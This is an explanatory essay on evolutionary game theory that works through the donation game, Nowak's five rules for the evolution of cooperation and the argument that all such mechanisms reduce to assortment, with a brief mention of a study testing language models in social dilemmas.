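# Whether all cooperation mechanisms reduce to assortment between cooperators

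## Why costly help needs an explanation

In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual, often at a cost to the helper. It is common at every scale of life, from cells in a body to people in a society. Costly help is puzzling because an individual that accepts help and gives none gets the benefit without the cost. It should therefore leave more descendants than the helpers around it, and after enough generations no helpers should be left.

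In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak sorted the main explanations into five mechanisms: help among relatives (kin selection), repeated meetings of the same two individuals (direct reciprocity), reputation (indirect reciprocity), clusters of neighbours (network reciprocity) and competition between groups (group selection). *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) extended the scheme to a wider class of games. A rival account treats the five as different ways of producing the same effect, assortment, which means that cooperators receive more than a random share of the cooperation around them. Judging between the two accounts requires a model simple enough to show exactly why cooperators fare badly when nothing protects them.

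### The donation game and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest such model is the donation game. A cooperator bears a cost c and gives its partner a benefit b, where b > c > 0. A defector bears no cost and gives no benefit. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoff depends on its own choice and its partner's as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
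| Player defects | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Yet two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators would get 2 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as is any game with the ranking T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker's payoff" of the lone cooperator.

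In the donation game, switching from cooperation to defection always gains a player the same amount, c. This is not true of other Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the version that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used for his computer tournaments, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, split these payoffs into a baseline of 1, a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and a deduction of 1 whenever both players cooperate. The deduction matters once a mechanism is at work. Taylor and Nowak show that under kin selection, for example, the general game can settle into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, which the donation game never does.

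Whether a sacrifice that benefits someone else creates a Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on how the payoffs rank. In the snowdrift game, where S is greater than P, cooperators and defectors can coexist without any special mechanism.

### Why defectors earn more

Suppose that N individuals play the donation game and that i of them are cooperators. The population is well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A cooperator finds i − 1 other cooperators among its N − 1 possible partners, and a defector finds i. Nowak's expressions for their average payoffs follow directly:

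fC = b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

fD = bi/(N − 1)

In a population of 101, with b = 3 and c = 1, they give these values.

| Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 3.00 | 1.98 |
| 76 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.50 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 1.01 |
| 26 | −0.25 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

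In every row with both types, the defector's payoff is 1.03 higher than the cooperator's. The defector avoids the cost of helping, which accounts for 1 of this difference. The other 0.03, or b/(N − 1), arises because a cooperator cannot be its own partner and so has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. This second part shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

The last column runs the other way. The average payoff is (b − c)i/N, which is highest when everyone cooperates and falls with each defector. One individual that switches to defection gains 1, and the others lose 3 between them. The early defectors do very well out of this: with 76 cooperators left, a defector earns 2.28, more than anyone earned under full cooperation. By the time only 26 remain it earns 0.78, and it is still ahead of the cooperators. (That full cooperation yields the highest average holds for every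 donation game but not for every Prisoner's Dilemma. Rand and Nowak (2013), in *Human cooperation*, give the condition as 2R > T + S; otherwise a mixed population can earn more in total.)

When partners meet at random, the high average does not sustain cooperation, because cooperating does not change how an individual's next partner behaves. The high average would sustain cooperation if partners' behaviour rose and fell together. *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) works out a case in which both partners always share one probability of cooperating, and there full cooperation wins whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. (The paper calls this case "well-mixed", which is not the usual sense of the term.)

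### From payoffs to selection

Payoffs matter to evolution when they determine which strategies spread. Fitness means reproductive success, and in a game it depends on what everyone else is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* illustrates this with the statistician R. A. Fisher's account of the sex ratio, in which the rarer sex has the higher individual fitness, so the population settles at equal numbers of males and females. In the donation game, the defectors' lead over cooperators is the same at every mixture, so cooperators gain no advantage by becoming rare.

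Replicator dynamics turn this into a rule of change. Strategies with above-average payoff grow in share and the others shrink, at a rate equal to the strategy's share times its lead over the average. Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population. Cooperators earn bx − c, defectors earn bx, and the average is (b − c)x. The cooperators' share then changes at the rate

x[(bx − c) − (b − c)x] = −cx(1 − x)

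which is negative at every mixture. With c = 1 and half the population cooperating, the share falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time.

The result does not depend on the benefit b, because cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population receive it equally often. Raising b from 3 to 300 would make a cooperative population far richer, but it would not slow the decline of cooperation in this equation. Bettencourt and colleagues trace this to the standard replicator equation, which assumes that individuals meet partners without regard to their own type and so sets the correlation between partners to zero.

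This result also means that defection is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) and cooperation is not. An ESS, a concept John Maynard Smith introduced in 1972, is a strategy that, once common, cannot be invaded by a rare alternative. In a population of defectors, a rare cooperator meets almost only defectors and earns −1 while they earn 0, so it disappears. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector earns 3 against their 2 and spreads. Taylor and Nowak caution that this test assumes an infinitely large population, and that selection does not necessarily protect an ESS in a finite one.

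None of this requires genes. Taylor and Nowak count imitation and learning as forms of reproduction, since a strategy can spread by being copied as well as by being inherited. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to six language models from 2024 and 2025. The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers then ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics on the scores, as if users were moving to whichever model performed better. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The drop was small because five of the six models nearly always defected from the start. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection drove it out.

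### What counts as a mechanism

Rand and Nowak define a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation as an interaction structure that can cause natural selection to favour cooperation over defection. The structure fixes how individuals meet to earn their payoffs and how they compete to reproduce. In the table above, a mechanism changes the rules of encounter in a way that can put the cooperators' column ahead of the defectors'. It does so only if the ratio of benefit to cost is high enough, and Nowak derives the threshold for each of his five mechanisms.

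Gratitude is a mechanism in the psychological sense, but not in the evolutionary sense used here. It makes people who have just received help more inclined to help someone else. Rand and Nowak call that pattern upstream reciprocity, and they insist that it needs an evolutionary explanation and does not supply one. In the donation game, grateful individuals in a well-mixed population of defectors lose c each time they pass help on, and b goes to whoever comes next, grateful or not. They receive help no more often than defectors do, so their gratitude leaves them worse off. Rand and Nowak also say that an evolutionary explanation is needed for strong reciprocity, which is rewarding cooperators and punishing the selfish even among anonymous strangers, and for parochial altruism, the preference for helping one's own group.

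Economists who work on mechanism design use "mechanism" in yet another sense, to mean a game that someone builds from scratch to obtain a desired outcome. Tewolde and colleagues, whose mechanisms include repetition, reputation, third-party mediators and contracts, say explicitly that theirs only modify an existing game. Players can still act as they would have without the modification.

### Two versions of the reduction claim

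The reduction claim is that every cooperation mechanism works by producing assortment. *Using Social Network Methods to Test for Assortment of Prosociality*, a study of Korean high-school students, states that any successful model of cooperation has an assortment feature, whether the model is of kin selection, reciprocity or cultural group selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, describes the familiar mechanisms as ways of achieving "a tendency for like to accompany like". The claim has two versions, and writers often shift between them.

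One version can be called partner assortment. *Banking on cooperation*, a study of how borrowers repay microfinance loans, explains that cooperators must interact preferentially with other cooperators, so that the average cooperator's group contains more cooperators than the average defector's.

The other version is about assortment in help received. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) require that carriers of the cooperative strategy receive more helpful acts from others than non-carriers do, whoever those others are. *Banking on cooperation* cites Fletcher and Doebeli for the partner version, an understandable slip because counting cooperators and counting helpful acts give the same answer when every carrier always helps and nobody else ever does. Fletcher and Doebeli begin with such a case and then say that, in general, the acts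 are what count.

The two counts differ as soon as help is conditional. An example is a large population in which half the individuals are defectors and half are discriminators, who help everyone except those they know to have a bad reputation. Each individual meets ten different strangers at random, once each. As in Taylor and Nowak's model of reputation, q is the probability that a discriminator knows its partner's record. The values of b and c are still 3 and 1.

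| Average over ten encounters | Records never known (q = 0) | Records known 80% of the time (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminators that either type meets | 5 | 5 |
| Helpful acts a discriminator receives | 5 | 5 |
| Helpful acts a defector receives | 5 | 1 |
| Discriminator's payoff | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Defector's payoff | 15 | 3 |

In the first row, both types meet five discriminators in either column, so partner assortment is zero throughout. But the order of the payoffs reverses, because defectors now receive one helpful act instead of five. Discriminators come out ahead only if the extra help they receive is worth more than the cost of the help they give. With q = 0.8, they still lose when they make up less than an eighth of the population, because most of their partners are defectors and they help one in five of those by mistake.

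The example is not contrived. In the model in *Evolution of cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2009), everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else, but individuals can condition their help on how closely another resembles them. Fletcher and Zwick found the same separation in repeated games, where the relatedness between partners' types is zero under random pairing, but a strategy of returning help for help can still spread. The partner version is therefore false as a claim about all mechanisms, but the help version holds in these cases and is the one worth testing.

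Some researchers do not make clear which version they mean. Bettencourt and colleagues say that kinship, reciprocity, networks and signalling all generate one quantity, a correlation between partners. Their symbol for a player's state can stand for a lasting strategy or for a single act, and reciprocity fits the formula only on the second reading. Strong altruism is help that leaves the helper with a net loss from its own act. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, describe the usual requirement for it as either positive assortment among cooperators or punishment of defectors. Listing punishment as an alternative is awkward for both versions, because a defector who is fined may have received as much help as anyone else. Punishment therefore counts as assortment only if harm counts as negative help.

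*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. In its computer experiment, programs that began as random code evolved the ability to copy themselves while suppressing destructive stealing, although their partners were random and they could not remember earlier encounters. The paper describes this as cooperation without memory or assortment. Random partners rule out partner assortment, but the other kind would still be present if programs that steal lost more to theft than programs that do not. Refraining from theft also differs from giving something up to help, so the donation game's arithmetic does not carry over directly. The result also depended on population structure when energy was unevenly distributed, as well-mixed populations collapsed into simpler, lower-energy programs while populations with local interactions kept both their energy and their complexity.

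## Nowak's five rules and where their thresholds come from

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) models each of the five mechanisms as a game between a cooperative strategy and a defecting one, with the payoffs of the donation game altered to reflect the mechanism. Defectors cannot invade if a cooperator earns more than a defector when everyone else cooperates, and cooperators can spread from small numbers if a cooperator earns more when everyone else defects.

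| Mechanism | Cooperator meets cooperator | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator | Rule | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | b − c | br − c | b(1 − r) | r > c/b | r > 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c | b | w > c/b | w > 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | b − c | −c(1 − q) | b(1 − q) | q > c/b | q > 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | b − c | H − c | b − H | b/c > k | k < 3 |
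| Group selection | (b − c)(n + m) | bm − c(n + m) | bn | b/c > 1 + n/m | n < 2m |

Here r is relatedness, w the probability that two players meet for another round, q the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, k the number of neighbours each individual has, n the maximum size of a group and m the number of groups. H, defined below, corrects for local competition. Two defectors earn 0 from each other in every row.

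### Kin selection

Relatedness (r), in its simplest sense, is the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Nowak gives two ways of building it into the game. John Maynard Smith's method adds r times the partner's payoff to each player's own, so a cooperator who helps a defector gets −c + rb. Alan Grafen's method changes who meets whom, so that each individual has a fraction r of its encounters with relatives who use its own strategy and the rest with random members of the population.

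The table shows Grafen's version. A cooperator among defectors still meets other cooperators in a fraction r of encounters, so its average payoff is br − c. A defector among cooperators meets other defectors in the same fraction, so its average payoff is b(1 − r). Cooperators do better than a defector among them if b − c > b(1 − r), and a cooperator does better than the defectors around it if br − c > 0. Both conditions reduce to r > c/b, which is called Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, so selection favours help between siblings but not between cousins.

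The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane supposedly anticipated the rule when he said in a pub that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. The story comes from Maynard Smith, and Nowak and Sigmund (2007) wonder in *How Populations Cohere* whether to trust Maynard Smith's memory. His method leads to the same inequality as Grafen's in the donation game, though not in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

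### Direct reciprocity

Two players always play a first round. They play a second with probability w, a third with probability w², and so on, so they play 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Cooperators use tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Defectors always defect.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, earning b − c in each round and (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. When tit-for-tat meets a defector, it loses c in the first round and the defector gains b. Both defect from then on and earn nothing more. Tit-for-tat therefore resists invasion if

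(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw, so w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the pair must have more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again after each round, which means they play more than 1.5 rounds on average.

Nowak chooses tit-for-tat because he holds that if it cannot withstand constant defection, no cooperative strategy can. The rule is thus a necessary condition, and a weak one because it ignores mistakes. A single accidental defection sends two tit-for-tat players into a long series of retaliations, and Nowak and Sigmund report that over time such a pair earns no more than two players who toss coins. In their simulations with errors, populations moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to a more forgiving variant, then to unconditional cooperation, and then back to defection. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that brought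 a high payoff and changes one that did not, recovers from errors much better. But even in an endlessly repeated game, it withstands constant defection only if b/c exceeds 2, whereas the simple rule requires only that b exceed c.

### Indirect reciprocity

In the reputation model the same two individuals need not meet again. The cooperators are discriminators, as in the earlier example. Two discriminators always help each other and earn b − c. A discriminator who meets a defector fails to recognise it with probability 1 − q, and then helps it. On average this costs the discriminator c(1 − q) and gives the defector b(1 − q). Discriminators resist invasion if

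b − c > b(1 − q)

which simplifies to bq > c, or q > c/b. With the usual numbers, a discriminator must know its partner's reputation more than a third of the time.

Dividing every entry in this row by 1 − q gives the row for direct reciprocity, with q in place of w. Meeting a defector again and hearing about one in advance have the same mathematical effect because both let a cooperator withhold help. Ito and Tanimoto claimed in 2018 that the five rules change the dilemma in five different ways. In *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* (2020), they reduced the number to four after seeing that the two reciprocity matrices match.

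The rule is simple because it generously assumes that a discriminator keeps its good name after turning away a defector and that learning a reputation does not reduce fitness. Nowak adds that nobody had yet exactly analyzed the realistic case, in which reputations come in degrees and people disagree about them.

### Network reciprocity

The individuals now occupy the nodes of a network, and each has k neighbours. A cooperator helps all its neighbours and needs no memory. It loses c for each neighbour it helps, and that neighbour gains b. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours therefore earns bi − ck, while a defector with the same neighbours earns bi.

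Two assumptions connect payoffs to reproduction. Under weak selection, fitness is 1 − ω + ωP, where P is the payoff and ω is very small, so the game has only a slight effect on fitness. Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies at each step and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. The same process can describe learning, if a random individual reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour instead of dying.

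The derivation uses pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores larger patterns. Because selection is weak, clusters form quickly while the overall share of cooperators changes slowly. The slow change can then be calculated with the clusters already in place. It follows an ordinary replicator equation, except that cooperators among defectors gain an amount H and defectors among cooperators lose the same amount:

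H = [(b − c)k − 2c] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

Both comparisons favour cooperators if H > c. Multiplying out gives (b − c)k − 2c > c(k² − k − 2), which simplifies to bk > ck², or b/c > k.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this condition is hard to meet. At k = 3, H is 1 and the two types tie. At k = 4, as on a square grid, H is 0.6 and defectors win. The remaining case is k = 2, a ring, where the formula for H divides by zero but the rule still holds. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) uses a different measure, the structure coefficient σ, which measures how much extra weight a population structure gives to encounters between players with the same strategy. The critical ratio of benefit to cost is (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). For a ring, σ is 3, so the critical ratio is 2 and cooperators win with a ratio of 3.

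The number of neighbours does not by itself determine whether cooperation is favoured. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) examined three update rules, including death–birth, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. Under birth–death updating, an individual first reproduces according to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a neighbour. For this rule, Nowak and colleagues give σ = 1 on every network where all individuals have the same number of neighbours. A large well-mixed population has the same value, so clustering gives cooperators no advantage. The rule b/c > k therefore depends on a particular way of filling vacancies as well as on the network, because how vacancies are filled determines who competes with whom.

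### Group selection

The last model divides the population into m groups of at most n individuals, who play the donation game only within their own group. Individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness, again under weak selection, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group exceeds its maximum size, usually a random member dies, but occasionally the group splits in two and another group, chosen at random, dies out. Only individuals reproduce, but groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often.

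If splitting is rare enough, a lone cooperator has to win two contests one after the other. Its lineage must first take over its own group, where selection is against it. The probability is

(1/n)[1 − (b − c + cn)ω/2]

which is less than the 1/n that a neutral newcomer would have. The group of cooperators must then displace the other m − 1 groups, and there selection is on its side:

(1/m)[1 + (b − c)(m − 1)ω/2]

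For small ω, the product exceeds the neutral value 1/(nm) if (b − c)(m − 1) > b − c + cn. This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which becomes the familiar b/c > 1 + n/m when there are many groups. The difference matters when there are few groups. With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of ten, the familiar condition requires at least six groups and the fuller one requires at least eight.

Migration raises the threshold. If each group accepts an average of z migrants during its lifetime, Nowak and Sigmund give the condition b/c > 1 + z + n/m. When b/c is 3, two migrants per group are enough to rule out cooperation, however many groups there are. More frequent splitting helps, because a mixed group can then produce a daughter group of only cooperators. In that case, cooperation can succeed even with two groups.

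Nowak obtains the matrix in the table by multiplying the game within groups by n and the contest between groups by m, then adding the two. Dividing the result by n + m gives Grafen's matrix for kin selection, with m/(m + n) in place of r. The threshold n < 2m is the same as r > 1/3.

### Dominance and two stable states

All five rules compare b/c with a critical number, but the two comparisons behind each rule show that they are not interchangeable. The next table gives a cooperator's lead over a defector in each situation, with group payoffs divided by n + m and direct reciprocity payoffs multiplied by 1 − w to put the rows on one scale.

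| Mechanism | Cooperator's lead when nearly all others cooperate | Cooperator's lead when nearly all others defect |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | br − c | br − c |
| Network reciprocity | H − c | H − c |
| Group selection | bm/(m + n) − c | bm/(m + n) − c |
| Direct reciprocity | bw − c | −c(1 − w) |
| Indirect reciprocity | bq − c | −c(1 − q) |

In the kin, network and group models, the lead is the same in both columns. Once it is positive, cooperators dominate, meaning they do better than defectors at every mixture and spread from small numbers until no defectors remain. With reciprocity, the lead in the last column stays negative unless w or q reaches 1. Passing the threshold makes cooperation stable once it is common, but defection remains stable too.

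In the first three models, a rare cooperator gets help from other cooperators through kinship, network links or a shared group. A rare reciprocator in a well-mixed population meets almost only defectors, who give it no help. It can reduce its losses by refusing to help them, at best to zero, but it cannot gain.

Reciprocators start to spread once their share of the population passes the point where their average payoff equals that of defectors. This critical share is c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)], or the same expression with q in place of w. For b = 3 and c = 1, it is one half at w = 0.5 and about half a percent at w = 0.99. Nowak's 2006 paper also lists conditions stricter than w > c/b. With the same b and c, reciprocators win from more than half of the possible starting mixtures (they have the larger basin of attraction) if w > 1/2. In a finite population under weak selection, a single reciprocator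 takes over more often than a neutral newcomer would if w > 3/5. Defection is still stable in the usual sense, but chance can carry the reciprocators past the critical share.

Ito and Tanimoto also separate the two reciprocity rules from the other three, calling direct and indirect reciprocity the "originators" of cooperation and the rest "boosters". The labels seem reversed, because it is reciprocity that cannot get started from a few individuals in a well-mixed population.

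### Beyond the donation game

In the donation game, R + P = T + S, because defecting gains c whatever the partner does. Taylor and Nowak drop this restriction and derive all five rules again. The result for reciprocity hardly changes. It requires w or q to exceed (T − R)/(T − P), and defection is always stable as well. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2.

For the other three mechanisms, the single threshold splits into two. Under kin selection, cooperators resist invasion if r > (T − R)/(R − S), and defectors resist it if r < (P − S)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs, these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4. Between them, each type can invade the other, so the two coexist. For siblings, with r = 1/2, the population settles at two thirds cooperators. Coexistence is possible whenever R + P < T + S, meaning that defecting gains more against a cooperator than against another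 defector. If R + P > T + S, there is instead a range in which cooperation and defection are both stable.

These thresholds depend on Maynard Smith's method, which Taylor and Nowak use for kin selection. Grafen's method gives 1/2 and 1/3 for the same payoffs, and siblings would end up cooperating fully. Taylor and Nowak's thresholds for group selection are also 1/2 and 1/3, with m/(m + n) in place of r, because Grafen's matrix and the group matrix are the same in every game of this kind. (With Grafen's matrix, Ito and Tanimoto would have counted three transformations instead of four.) Maynard Smith's method adds a relative's payoff to one's own, while Grafen's builds in partner assortment by having individuals meet their own kind more often. These are different models that happen to agree in the donation game.

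### What the list leaves out

Nowak did not present the five rules as complete. His 2006 paper also mentions "green beard" models, in which cooperators recognise one another by an arbitrary label, and games that individuals may decline to play. Taylor and Nowak were unsure whether labels are a separate mechanism or need a spatial setting to work. By 2010 Nowak and colleagues had concluded that cooperators with similar labels cluster in a space of traits, much as neighbours do in physical space. They therefore classed labels, along with networks, under the broader heading of "spatial selection".

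Optional participation is harder to classify. If players can cooperate, defect or stay out, some cooperation usually persists, though its level oscillates. Taylor and Nowak note that this happens even in well-mixed populations, and they describe the result as a relaxed dilemma.

Nowak wrote in his manuscript that it was unclear whether punishment alone is a mechanism, but in the published version he wrote that it is not. He gave the same reason both times, that every existing model of punishment also relied on reputation, groups or networks. Taylor and Nowak add that punishment only extends the game from two actions to three, and that someone who punishes is already practising reciprocity, direct if the offence was against the punisher and indirect if it was against somebody else. The argument about a third action would also exclude staying out of the game, which can sustain some cooperation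 without any of the five mechanisms. Punishment's dependence on other mechanisms is a better reason for leaving it off the list, although that reason reflects the models available at the time.

### What the list classifies

Nowak's five rules cover different kinds of mechanism. Networks and groups are arrangements of a population, and cooperators in them can help indiscriminately, but direct and indirect reciprocity need conditional strategies, as Taylor and Nowak point out. A mechanism can still be defined as an interaction structure if the structure is the repetition or the flow of information, and tit-for-tat or discrimination is the behaviour that uses it. But the structure alone then does not favour cooperation. For example, when unconditional cooperators play repeatedly against defectors, the defectors get the higher payoff in every round.

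Kin selection fits even less well. The quantities k, n and m describe how a population is organised, and w and q are probabilities of particular events, but r in Grafen's model is the fraction of encounters reserved for one's own kind, which is already a measure of assortment, whatever produced it. The kin rule therefore gives the amount of assortment that cooperation requires, while the network and group rules describe arrangements that can produce it.

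Nowak and colleagues have responded by narrowing the term "kin selection". They count it as a mechanism when individuals recognise their relatives and act accordingly, a definition Rand and Nowak repeat in 2013. Relatives who help each other only because they live side by side then fall under spatial selection. This separates the categories more cleanly, but it also makes kin selection a behavioural rule, which is hard to reconcile with Rand and Nowak's insistence that mechanisms are structures and that behaviours need explaining. It also departs from Grafen's model, in which r > c/b holds even though no individual recognises another.

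Taylor and Nowak have been firmer in resisting attempts to merge the five rules. They offer two cases against the view that kin and group selection are one process. Individuals who recognise kin can cooperate in a well-mixed population that has no groups, and groups can compete culturally when their members are unrelated. These cases show that either process can occur without the other, but they don't show that the two obey different conditions. The matching matrices suggest that the conditions need not differ.

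Nowak and colleagues also reject the claim that relatedness explains all cooperation. They object that Hamilton's rule written in terms of b and c covers only special games, that the calculations behind it assume weak selection, and that r can be adjusted to fit any case. The first objection applies equally to the five rules of 2006, and the second applies to the network and group rules. Both papers accept that every mechanism can be seen as producing assortment, but they hold that assortment is a consequence of a mechanism and not a mechanism itself.

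By 2013 Rand and Nowak were calling network reciprocity "spatial selection" and group selection "multilevel selection", but their list still had five mechanisms. They also stressed that mechanisms interact. Repetition and spatial structure can reinforce or undermine each other, depending on how much there is of each. Other researchers differ on what counts as a mechanism. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) compares its three forms of reciprocity as three mechanisms, although Rand and Nowak expressly exclude generalized reciprocity, which means passing help on after receiving it.

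*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) gives the latest definition. It still cites the 2006 paper and defines a mechanism as an interaction structure, but now one that "improves the chances of cooperators to prevail". This is looser than the 2013 wording, which required the structure to be able to make selection favour cooperation.

The new simulations show that even when w > c/b holds, the level of cooperation can still depend on population size and mutation rate. The main simulations use endlessly repeated games, so w is effectively 1 and every donation game satisfies the rule. With 100 individuals and one mutation per 10,000 updates, many donation games stayed at low payoffs. With 1,000 individuals and one mutation per 100 updates, strategies that remember only the previous round reached the maximum payoff in all the Prisoner's Dilemmas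 tested. In further runs with populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation remained high even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

Nowak traces the difference to how cooperation begins and ends. Mutation produces strategies resembling tit-for-tat, and small clusters of them invade a population of defectors. Cooperation later collapses when reciprocators drift toward helping everyone and defectors exploit them. In a large population, frequent mutation slows this drift by maintaining a mixture of strategies. Cooperation also depends on which mutants appear. In these simulations, many new strategies cooperate almost always or almost never after a given outcome. When Nowak instead drew the probabilities of cooperating uniformly, few games reached the maximum payoff.

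## The assortment account: what cooperators and defectors receive from others

Nowak starts from particular ways of organising a population and works out when each favours cooperators, whereas Fletcher and Doebeli start from the payoffs. They split each individual's payoff into a part that comes from its own behaviour and a part that comes from the behaviour of others, and they use the second part to explain the puzzle of costly help. They call the source of this second part the interaction environment, meaning the helpful acts that an individual receives from others.

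### Splitting the payoff

Their model is a public goods game played in groups of N. Each cooperator gives up c to add b to a common pot, where b > c > 0. Defectors add nothing, and all N players share the pot equally, so if k players cooperate, each player receives kb/N. Unlike in the donation game, a cooperator gets part of its own contribution back.

| | From own act | From others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
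| Cooperator | b/N − c | (k − 1)b/N | kb/N − c |
| Defector | 0 | kb/N | kb/N |

In a group of four with two cooperators, where b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator loses 0.25 by its own act and receives 0.75 from the other cooperator, for a total of 0.5. A defector receives 1.5. If b rises to 6, a cooperator gains 0.5 by its own act and 2 in total, while a defector receives 3. In both cases, a defector gets 1 more than a cooperator.

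The sign of b/N − c separates strong altruism, where the helper's own act leaves it with a net loss, from weak altruism, where the act leaves it with a net gain but still gives each partner more. Inside a mixed group the distinction makes no difference to who is ahead. A cooperator recovers b/N from its own contribution, but a defector has one more cooperator among its partners, which is worth exactly b/N. The two amounts cancel and leave the cost c. (Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, argues that this way of treating weak altruism brings in a new concept of altruism.)

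Selection depends on averages over all the groups in the population. Let eC be the average number of cooperators among the N − 1 partners of a cooperator, and eD the average number among the partners of a defector. Cooperators spread if

eC·b/N + b/N − c > eD·b/N

Multiplying by N/b and rearranging gives

eC − eD > cN/b − 1

For strong altruism, cN/b is greater than 1, so eC must exceed eD. For weak altruism, the right-hand side is negative, so cooperators can spread even if they have slightly fewer cooperating partners than defectors do. Cooperators therefore need to receive more help from others than defectors do only when altruism is strong. All help in the donation game is strongly altruistic, because helpers get nothing back from their own acts.

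### Three ways of forming groups

Suppose that a quarter of a large population cooperates and that everyone plays in groups of four, with c = 1. When b = 3, altruism is strong and eC − eD must exceed 1/3. When b = 6, altruism is weak and the difference need only exceed −1/3.

| How groups form | eC | eD | Cooperator, b = 3 | Defector, b = 3 | Cooperator, b = 6 | Defector, b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
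| At random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| Complete sorting by type | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Exactly one cooperator in each | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The population's average payoff is the same in every row, 0.5 when b = 3 and 1.25 when b = 6, so the way groups form changes only how the payoff is divided between cooperators and defectors.

When groups form at random, cooperators and defectors have the same expected number of cooperating partners, p(N − 1), where p is the share of cooperators in the population. Both types therefore receive the same amount from others on average, so weak altruism spreads because b/N exceeds c, and strong altruism declines because b/N is less than c. Some biologists have concluded from this that only strong altruism is real altruism. Fletcher and Doebeli reply that this distinction determines whether altruism spreads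 only when groups form at random. With complete sorting, strong altruism spreads whenever b exceeds c.

With one cooperator in each group, weak altruists do worse than defectors, although each gains 0.5 from its own act. A larger benefit would not change this, because eC − eD is −1 and the threshold cN/b − 1 is always higher than that. However, every group can contain exactly one cooperator only while cooperators are a quarter of the population. If their share falls and they still never meet one another, some groups contain no cooperator, and the defectors there receive nothing. With b = 6, the two types do equally well when cooperators are a tenth of the population, so weak altruists become less common without dying out. Strong altruists die out because each earns −0.25 however few they are.

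Fletcher and Doebeli also write their condition in the form of Hamilton's rule:

[(eC + 1)/N − eD/N]·b > c

The expression in brackets takes the place of relatedness, r. It is the chance that a cooperator gets help from a randomly chosen member of its group, itself included, minus the chance that a defector does. It equals 1 with complete sorting and 0 with one cooperator in each group. In random groups of four it equals 1/4, only because a cooperator gets back a quarter of its own contribution. A positive r in this formula therefore does not show that cooperators receive more from others than defectors do.

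### Where the difference comes from

The simplest way to make eC exceed eD is to match some pairs by type and leave the rest to chance, as in Grafen's version of kin selection. Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza modelled the same arrangement in 1982, as Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021) recount in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*. Let r be the probability of a matched meeting. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)p. The difference is r, whatever p may be. In the donation game, cooperators receive rb more than defectors and pay c, so they spread if

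rb > c

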